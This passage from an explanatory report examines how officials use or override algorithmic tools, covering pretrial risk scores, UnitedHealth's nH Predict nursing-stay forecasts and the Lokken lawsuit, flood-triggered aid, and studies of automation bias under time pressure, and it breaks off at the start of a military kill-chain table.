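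Officers have found ways around the cap. They can describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without recording an override, and let the judge draw the conclusion. They can also change the inputs. One officer said that when a defendant is close to the line between release and detention, he alters the answers about employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changes. It usually doesn't, but when it does, he sometimes lets the new answer stand.

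The tool's questions are vague enough that an officer can change an answer to get the recommendation she wants. In one agency, an officer counted a defendant as employed if he worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 and didn't count odd jobs. When an officer changes an answer this way, the log records that she agreed with the tool. If she formally overrides 15 of 100 recommendations, writes a paragraph meant to sway the decision in ten other cases and adjusts an answer in five more, the log will show 85% agreement even though she tried to steer 30 cases.

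Staff may still have discretion after the formal override is removed. Riley heard about one place without an override policy where the head of pretrial services got on well with the judges and arranged for her supervisors' own written accounts of defendants to go into the files.

Agreeing with the score is not always the safer choice for an official. Some officers rejected recommendations to release people charged with rape or child sexual abuse because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. One preferred to recommend no bond and "let the judge override me". After prosecutors made officers at another agency feel personally responsible for the recommendations, the agency added a disclaimer to its reports saying that the software generated the recommendations and that they did not reflect the opinion of anyone on the staff. In the earlier calculation, fear of blame can make c negative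 for a departure towards detention, even when the paperwork alone would make it positive.

### The case for demanding reasons

There is a good argument for requiring an explanation from officials who override a recommendation rather than from those who follow it. The recommendation is the same for everyone with the same score and charge. An official who overrides it treats one of them differently, and that person can reasonably ask why. Without a written reason, the file doesn't show whether the official acted on a hunch about someone's manner or on a credible threat against a witness.

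Some departures in Riley's interviews deserve such scrutiny. One officer said she would not want to release a homeless person who used heroin every day, because she feared he would use again and die. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, so she was in effect proposing jail for a purpose the tool was not built to serve. Another officer said he recommended against bond for people accused of sexual offences against children solely because of "the optics". A judge can reject that reason if the officer writes it down. Virginia already requires written reasons, but an officer worried about optics can cite the seriousness of the charge instead.

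Making overrides harder can improve or worsen decisions, depending on which overrides it stops. Suppose staff would otherwise make 100 overrides, of which 60 correct a mistake by the tool and 40 introduce a new one, for a net gain of 20 correct decisions. Requiring a reason for each override then halves the number. If the requirement stops 35 bad overrides and 15 good ones, the remaining 50 produce a net gain of 40. If it stops 15 bad overrides and 35 good ones, it also leaves 50 overrides, but they produce no net gain.

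The evidence on the quality of overrides suggests that requiring a reason for an override could help or harm. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse when they departed from the tool, so a rule that made them hesitate might have helped. At the Allegheny hotline, workers often departed from scores that were wrong, so the same rule might have left more children without a visit. The length of the required reason also matters, because one as short as Kentucky's "flight risk" takes the judge little work and gives a reviewer almost no information.

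Asking for reasons in every case would remove the imbalance, but it takes much more staff time. If an office has 1,000 cases and 30 overrides, and each reason takes ten minutes to write, giving reasons for only the overrides takes five hours, while giving them for every case takes about 167. Officials who have to write that many may start pasting in the same sentence.

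## How does a forecast become a target or a trigger?

A forecast gives a date or an amount that an organisation can build into its plans, whereas a ranking shows only which case to take first. If a rehabilitation manager knows only that Mrs Jansen will probably stay longer than Mr Cole, he can do little more than decide whose discharge to arrange first. If software predicts 25 days for Mrs Jansen and 17 for Mr Cole, the manager can reserve 42 bed-days, budget for them, and later compare the actual stays with that figure.

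A forecast becomes a target when managers judge staff by how closely events match it. It becomes a trigger when people agree beforehand that a predicted value above some threshold will set off an action.

### Predicting the length of a nursing stay

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible get it through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more money when a member's stay in a facility is shorter.

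After a hospital stay, some patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. Insurers including UnitedHealthcare, the largest, hire naviHealth to manage this care. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, has owned naviHealth since 2020. The naviHealth software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patient records. From this it predicts the patient's medical needs and discharge date, according to the legal complaint that ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) summarises.

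Medicare coverage depends on whether the patient needs skilled care every day and whether, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide it, not on an expected discharge date. Two 80-year-old women with the same broken hip may get the same 17-day forecast, but if one of them develops an infection on day 10, she may still qualify for coverage on day 25.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a stay is still medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only people who can deny coverage. The memorandum calls nH Predict a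 "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead.

### The 1% target

*Denied by AI*, by reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describes a much stronger role for the forecast. It says that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not comply faced dismissal. The target was 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database that cites documents STAT obtained. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

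For a single patient with a 17-day forecast, a 1% margin is about four hours. An overall target is less rigid because long and short stays can cancel out. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, for a total of 850 days. A 3% margin gives her 25.5 extra days to distribute among them, and a 1% margin gives her 8.5. If one patient needs nine more days than predicted, she misses the 1% target unless another patient leaves earlier than forecast.

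Under a target like this, a wrong forecast counts against the coordinator, when it would normally count against the model. She is also the person most likely to know that the forecast is wrong, since she talks to the patient and the facility.

Even if UnitedHealth's account of who signs denials is accurate, the forecast could still determine when many stays end. A coordinator without the power to deny coverage could stop approving further days around the predicted date and refer the case to a physician, who would have to decide whether coverage should continue. The forecast would then set the date of the review, although the physician would still have formal authority over its result.

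There is some evidence that physicians also used the forecast in their reasoning. In STAT's investigation, Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director asserted that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify, citing among the grounds a predicted stay of 16.6 days, which was based on other patients. This is one case, and it doesn't show what the physician would have concluded without the prediction.

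A spokesman for naviHealth told KFF Health News that the algorithm does not make coverage decisions and that its predicted stays "are estimates only", according to *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The article also notes that naviHealth's website advertised the money it saved insurers by restricting care.

### What the Senate found

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published a report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers, Humana and CVS. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives the share of requests for advance approval that UnitedHealthcare initially denied:

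| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall rate hardly moved while the rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold, so anyone looking only at the published total would have missed the increase.

These figures cover admission to a facility, not length of stay, though they are often cited as evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make admission decisions. According to an internal presentation from January 2022, a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. The company replied that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions.

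It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee calls 2022 the first full year, which would fit the rise in denials. According to UnitedHealth Group's memorandum, naviHealth started in July 2019. If that is right, it was already working for UnitedHealthcare during half of 2019, when the insurer denied just 1.4% of nursing-facility requests. But according to the memorandum, naviHealth began with "certain" services, so the two dates could both be correct if it took over admissions later.

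In the same period, UnitedHealthcare tested other software, including a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a reviewer. Early tests of this model produced more denials. According to the minutes, the additional denials came from finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The subcommittee did not establish how much of the overall increase in denials came from any one tool. It called the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion, and recommended rules to keep such technology from unduly influencing reviewers.

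The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) later examined 19 insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests to these insurers for admission to nursing facilities and denied 14% of the requests it handled. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

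That is strong evidence that first reviews were faulty, though it again concerns admissions. It isn't an error rate for all denials, because patients appealed only 18% of denials across the insurers in the review, and those may have been the strongest cases. This problem is worse for the "90% error rate" often cited in news about nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to a lawsuit which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of 100,000 patients denied coverage, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, or how many days the forecasts were off.

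### The Lokken lawsuit

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, claiming that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law pre-empted them. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The court therefore has to determine whether the company kept that promise, which it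 could do without deciding whether the forecasts were any good.

A magistrate judge then expanded the plaintiffs' access to UnitedHealth's records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the reports of a 1% target. The company argued that the plaintiffs wrongly assumed the tool makes coverage determinations, but the magistrate left that dispute for later.

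By the autumn of 2026, the case had not reached trial, and the court had not certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. A scheduling order from May had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose their experts on class certification. In August, the two sides were still arguing over a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). No court has yet determined whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

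### When a forecast makes itself accurate

If coverage ends on the predicted day 17 and the patient can't afford to stay, she leaves that day, even if she needs another week. The record shows a forecast of 17 days and a stay of 17 days, and those two numbers don't indicate whether she was ready to leave.

Suppose five patients each get a forecast of 17 days.

| Patient | Days needed | Days recorded if coverage ends on day 17 |
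|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 17 | 17 |
| C | 20 | 17 |
| D | 24 | 17 |
| E | 30 | 17 |
| Average | 21 | 16.4 |

The forecast differs from the number of days the patients needed by an average of 5.2 days, but from their recorded stays by only 0.6 days. It looks almost nine times as accurate as it is because the insurer acted on it.

The error can also grow, as it can with selection feedback. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will forecast an average stay of 16.4 days for such patients. If the insurer then ends coverage at 16.4 days for the next five patients with the same needs, their recorded stays will average 15.9 days, and the forecast after that will be lower still. The average keeps falling because some patients recover quickly and leave before the cutoff, while the insurer has cut short the long stays that would have offset theirs.

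The original records may have had this problem before anyone used the software. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", in remarks that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or their insurance is poor. A model trained on their stays will predict short stays for similar patients, even if those patients have better coverage.

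The example assumes that everyone leaves when coverage ends. In reality, some patients stay because they or their families pay, as the Lokken family did, or because they win an appeal. These cases are useful data if the insurer records when the patient actually left, not just when coverage stopped. To find out whether forecasts are self-fulfilling, an auditor would also need to know whether the facility's clinicians or the insurer ended each stay, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Many falls or returns to hospital in the following month would suggest that stays were ending too soon.

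A simple first check is to count how many patients leave on exactly the predicted day. If a model forecasts 17-day stays for 1,000 patients, and 60 leave on day 16, 400 on day 17 and 50 on day 18, recovery alone is unlikely to explain the spike. The spike would not prove that patients were harmed, because some might have been ready to go home on day 12 and stayed because someone was paying. UnitedHealth points out in its memorandum that Congress wanted private plans to control costs, and preventing unnecessary days is a legitimate way to do that.

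The best test would be to hide the forecast from coordinators for a random group of patients, then compare their length of stay and later health with those of other patients. If the group stayed longer but recovered no better, the forecast would have been preventing unnecessary care, whereas longer stays with better recovery would mean it had been cutting necessary care. The Lokken documents are unlikely to show which is happening, partly because the March order exempts the data and source code behind nH Predict.

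### When planners adjust a forecast

Setting a strict target means assuming that staff add little by departing from the forecast. Companies that predict sales have tested this assumption thousands of times, because their planners routinely adjust the software's figures and can later compare both versions with actual sales.

In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

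One explanation for the difference in size is that a planner needs a reason to make a large change. She may cut a forecast from 1,000 units to 600 because she knows that a supermarket has cancelled a promotion. If she raises it to 1,020, she may only be reacting to last week's sales or showing that she has looked at the figure.

Later research is less favourable to planners. In *Forecast Value Added in Demand Planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments improved forecasts for only just over half of the products. As before, lowering a forecast usually helped, particularly when the change was large, and raising it was more likely to do harm. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This resembles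 the finding that most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow the tool.

These results support limits on some adjustments, but not a 1% limit on all of them. Such a limit permits small changes, which are often useless, and discourages the large ones, which have the best record. It would stop the planner who knows about the cancelled promotion from correcting the forecast. Nursing care is different enough that helpful changes may not go in the same direction. A coordinator who extends a stay by ten days may know about an infection or may just be generous. An insurer could find out which by recording the reasons for long extensions and checking them against how patients recovered.

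Sales data can hide mistakes in the same way as nursing records. If a shop expects to sell 100 coats and stocks 100, it can't sell more, even if 130 customers want one. When the coats sell out, the forecast will look perfect, and a planner who had proposed 130 will seem to have overestimated demand. The shop can discover the mistake only if it records when the coats ran out or how many customers asked for one afterwards.

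### Money released by a flood forecast

Disaster agencies use forecasts as triggers to act sooner. Aid usually arrives after a flood, when people have already sold animals or borrowed money to eat. Under forecast-based funding, donors, agencies and governments agree in advance on a threshold, a plan and a sum of money. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out before the flood.

Bangladesh used such a plan on the Jamuna river in July 2020. It had two triggers. Agencies were to get ready when the river was forecast to be more than 50% likely to exceed the level of a one-in-five-year flood. They were to start distributing aid when a forecast five days ahead showed the water passing a set height above the official danger level. After the forecasts crossed these thresholds, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund provided $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used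 part of it to send about 23,000 households $53 each.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) compared households that had received the money before the flood with similar ones that had received none. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The agencies had not chosen recipients at random, so other differences between the households could explain part of the result. The study also compared early cash with no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood instead of after it.

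In this plan, people exercised their authority earlier than usual, deciding months before the flood how much risk would justify spending the money. At that point they had time to disagree, and nobody yet knew which villages would benefit. They deliberately left officials little to decide when the forecast came. An official making a new decision in July might have waited until the flood was certain, for fear of wasting the money.

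The river forecast was also easier to check than a predicted nursing stay. Paying a family $53 does not affect the river's level, so a gauge can show afterwards whether the forecast was right. But ending a patient's coverage on the predicted day helps cause the stay to end when the model predicted.

A threshold still has to balance false alarms against missed floods. Suppose that acting early costs $50 per household and prevents $150 of losses if the flood comes. Early action is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a flood is above one in three:

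chance of flood × $150 > $50

If agencies act on well-calibrated forecasts of a 60% chance of flooding, no flood will follow in four cases out of ten. Acting early means accepting some false alarms, so a single one is not evidence that anybody made a mistake. Learning whether the threshold was right takes a long time, since a one-in-five-year flood will occur only about four times in 20 years.

An official who releases money because the agreed trigger was met has done what she was asked to do. If no flood follows, the people who chose the threshold should answer for it, and they can point to their calculation for accepting some false alarms. They should also answer for floods that ruin homes without reaching the trigger. Families hit by those floods receive nothing in advance and may never learn that a plan existed. A false alarm in Bangladesh leaves a poor family with $53 it did not need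 for a flood. When a forecast wrongly predicts that a patient will be ready to leave on day 17, she or her family bears the cost unless she appeals and wins.

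## What does time pressure do to human review?

A reviewer who has 240 files and time to check only 24 signs the other 216 without reading them, so she forms no judgement of those files for the software to influence. Most hurried officials have at least some time for each case, and time pressure can change how they use that time in three ways.

Reviewers who are short of time may do less checking of their own. A caseworker with two minutes for a home-care application, for example, reads the half-page summary and never opens the sixty pages of notes. Reviewers may also rely more on whatever they saw first, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. People start from an initial figure and adjust away from it, and under time pressure they may stop adjusting sooner. Or reviewers may neglect the software's advice, because reading and weighing it also takes time.

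These effects would produce different results. If time pressure only reduces checking, people should make more mistakes with or without software. If it strengthens anchoring, they should move towards the software's advice when they see it first, but stick to their own answer when they have to give one before seeing the advice. If it makes them neglect the advice, they should agree with the software less often and lose the benefit when it is right.

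Agreeing with a program more often under time pressure can be reasonable. Suppose an official is right 90% of the time when she can work slowly and 60% of the time when she is rushed, while a program is right 80% of the time either way. She should rely on the program more when she is rushed.

### Two seconds to compare two faces

Border officers often have to decide quickly whether a passport photo shows the person in front of them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 members of the public on 78 pairs of faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then answered "same" or "different", saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

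| Viewing time | Correct before seeing the verdict | Correct after seeing it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The first column of results is worked out from the study's reported averages.)

When people had the least time, the system helped them most and they changed their answers more often. But they had made more initial mistakes, so they also disagreed with the system more often. For every 100 initial mistakes, participants changed about 48 answers after two seconds of viewing and 46 after ten. Most of the additional changes may therefore reflect worse first answers, with little change in how readily people accepted the system's answers.

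Hua and colleagues expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, its verdict reduced their accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

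Participants also rejected much of the system's correct advice. In the roughly 3,000 cases where they were wrong at first and the system was right, they switched to its answer only about half the time. Someone who always copied the system's answer would have scored 92.3%.

### Advice before or after the first answer

Everyone in the face-matching study answered before seeing the system's verdict, so the study couldn't test whether the order matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the order in a game where people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

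In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Some had no AI, some saw an AI recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and another group got a random mixture. Some participants also had on-screen timers, including one that allowed 60 seconds per alien but did not cut anyone off.

| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Followed poor advice, without timers | Followed poor advice, with timers |
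|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

"Poor advice" means a recommendation of either a wrong medicine or a second-best one, which earned half a mark. People who saw the advice first followed poor advice significantly more often with timers than without them. Among those who answered first, the rise was small and inconclusive. Anchoring predicts this difference. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since a hurried player could pick the second-best medicine without advice, but that would apply to both groups.

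The timers lowered scores most among people working without the AI, by 15 points. The AI alone would have scored 70%, which is barely better than a person with no timer but far better than a person with one. Relying on the AI more under time pressure was therefore sensible on average, although it meant accepting more of its mistakes.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues turned timers on and off every five minutes and found that the timers did not significantly increase how often people followed poor advice. People who had worked with a timer kept working at about the same pace after it was removed. If officials behave the same way, a month of strict quotas could keep an agency's reviews hasty long after the backlog is cleared, though a short online game is weak evidence for this.

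### Pathologists against a countdown

Experts may respond differently from people playing a game. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

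To measure how far the AI moved the experts, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its figure. The countdown increased reliance slightly, raising the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, her final estimate would be 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

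Such small shifts can matter near a threshold. One method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with too few can produce a false negative. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert followed its estimate across the 25% threshold. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

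The study's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 harmful changes. Half were made with the countdown and half without, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It may have made them worse, since the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But each average covers only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher. But the figure may include errors the AI didn't cause, because no group repeated the task without it. Estimates of tumour cells are notoriously inconsistent, and some experts might have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also caution that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases,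 not from a clock on each one.

### Weak and strong automation bias

An official may follow wrong advice because she never looked at the evidence against it, or despite having looked. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. A caseworker shows the weak form if she signs a program's proposal without opening the medical notes, even though she has time to. She shows the strong form if she reads the notes, concludes that the applicant needs more help, and signs the proposal anyway.

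Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. They argue that in the strong form, the official treats the machine as a higher authority and gives up the judgement her job requires. The remedies should differ too, because a prompt to open the notes might help a caseworker who skipped them but would not help one who had already read them.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8%, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a game in which Klingbeil and colleagues had players choose whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who thought their partner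 very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI.

The paper also counts the pathologists' 38 harmful changes as strong automation bias, which is harder to accept. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. When they saw the images again, the AI's figure was already on the screen, so some may never have formed a second opinion that it could change.

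A more general objection is that people who defer may just be sensibly unsure of themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high risk, and the officer follows it because it has usually been right, even though he knows its data contain too few people with such earnings. The researchers consider him biased however unsure he is, because he has a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

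That reply works when the official has such a reason. Without one, a wrong result is poor evidence of bias. In the face-matching study, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. They had called their own answer a guess in 72 of those cases and definite in only 15. Even their definite first answers were right only 74% of the time, while the system was right 92% of the time, so following it was a good policy even though it sometimes led to errors.

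Time pressure also affects whether an error counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues treat evidence as accessible only if someone with the official's training could reasonably be expected to find it and recognise what it means. If her workload makes that impossible, her error is not automation bias on their account. They apply this to analysts who had only seconds to approve a military target. The distinction affects who should answer for a mistake, because calling it "bias" attributes it to the official's thinking, when whoever set her quota may be at fault. But there is no sharp line between too little time and enough. An official with five minutes for a file that needs 20 can't check everything, but she can look at the most doubtful point.

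### What a signature can mean after three seconds

Suppose an insurer's software proposes to deny 1,000 claims, and a physician has 50 minutes to sign the denials. She has three seconds for each, which is enough to read a name and a billing code but not to consider whether the patient needed the treatment, so her signature can't show that she did.

The physician's signature could mean that she has approved the rule that selected the claims. If the software looks for scans that a clinic billed twice, approving the rule may be enough, because nothing in a patient's medical history would make a duplicate bill valid. If the software recommends ending payment for nursing care, the right decision depends on facts about each patient that she hasn't read, and her signature only gives legal authority to a decision made by the software.

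She could use the same 50 minutes to read ten randomly chosen files for five minutes each. If 10% of the proposed denials were wrong, she would have about a 65% chance of drawing at least one, and reading it might show her what was wrong with the rule. If only 1% were wrong, that chance would fall to about 10%. A small sample can reveal a bad rule, but it does little to protect the few patients wrongly denied under a mostly sound one. Those patients need another way to reach a person with time to read their file.

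### What happens after months of use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use an algorithm. The paper describes three patterns: people may come to accept the algorithm's output with less and less scrutiny, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when to trust it.

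Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a trial should measure. For example, caseworkers might get 70 of 100 cases right without software, 80 on their first day with it, and 74 after six months.

- The immediate effect is 80 − 70 = +10.
- The habituation effect, from getting used to the software, is 74 − 80 = −6.
- The global effect, from having the software all along instead of never, is 74 − 70 = +4.

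If the software then breaks down and the caseworkers get only 65 right without it, they are worse at the job than if they had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference, here 65 − 70 = −5, the skilling effect.

Software that makes people's unaided work worse can also distort a trial. Suppose researchers show the same caseworkers the software's advice in a random half of their cases, and the caseworkers get 74% right with it and 65% without it. The software appears to add nine correct decisions per 100. But if the caseworkers would have got 70% right had they never had the software, the true gain is four. Dane County's bail trial used this kind of design. Imai and colleagues checked whether showing a recommendation in one case affected the judge's later decisions. They found no sign that it did, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

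To avoid the problem, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the software throughout and others never to use it, while the rest start or stop at different times. This design separates the four effects but requires more people to get equally precise results.

There is some evidence that reliance grows with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in his experiments relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their deliberation. When the systems later made mistakes, people who had come to rely on them were less able to spot even obvious ones. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect. A run of good advice may also have contributed to the steep fall in accuracy in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, where, according to *Augmentation or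 erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct to make the system seem credible before it started to err.

Reliance can also decline. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it make early mistakes, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia used risk assessments less over time.

### When hurried people ignore the advice

An aid doesn't always help people who are short of time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an airport security experiment, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, mainly because participants missed more target items. They were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). People may have checked less under pressure, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether they followed the aid too much or too little.

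Research by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, gives clearer evidence of neglect of AI advice. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation usually made them rely on it less, while giving them less time to study the problem before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance. People may keep their first answer when they don't have time to work out why the AI disagrees.

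Advice from language models can be long, which adds a further complication. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a model while others used conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts that access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. The trial shows that doctors can fail to benefit from good advice, but it did not test the effect of time pressure, so it does not show whether a shortage of time was the reason.

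More experienced reviewers seem to defer less to AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Pathologists also gave AI advice less weight if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Deferring less protects experts from some bad advice, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. Rosbach and colleagues observed that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

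Together, the experiments suggest that hurried people are most likely to defer to advice when it comes before they have formed a view, when they doubt their own answer, and when checking takes much longer than agreeing. They are most likely to ignore advice when they have already settled on an answer, trust their own experience, or have no time left to consider a disagreement. The evidence is strongest for the effect of when the advice appears, because Swaroop and colleagues varied this at random.

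Asking officials to answer before they see the advice makes them defer to it less, but it slows them down. With timers running, participants in the alien game spent 55 seconds on each puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when the advice came first. At those speeds, they would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29, with almost the same accuracy. Answering first mainly helped people who tended to follow poor advice, whose scores on hard puzzles rose from 55% to 70%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agency with too few reviewers could show the advice first in easy cases and initially withhold it in hard ones, if it can tell them apart. Child-protection teams in Colorado decided within minutes and still did better with a score than without one, so a short deadline doesn't necessarily make people either obey an aid or ignore it.

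## Who chooses the target when software proposes it?

An agency can repay a parent who wrongly lost a benefit, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building. Armed forces divide the decision to attack among several people, in a sequence they call the kill chain. The people traditionally involved include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The details vary between armies and weapons, but a simplified chain looks like this:

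| Step | What people do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collect images, radar tracks and messages | Pick out objects such as vehicles |
| Nomination | Propose an object, a building or a person as a target | Rank candidates and draft a list |
| Checking | Confirm what the target is and who is nearby | Bring together records about it |
| Legal review | Advise whether an attack would be lawful | Supply the file that the lawyer reads |
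| Approval | Authorise the attack | Suggest an order of priority |
| Strike | Launch the weapon | Send the target's details to the crew |

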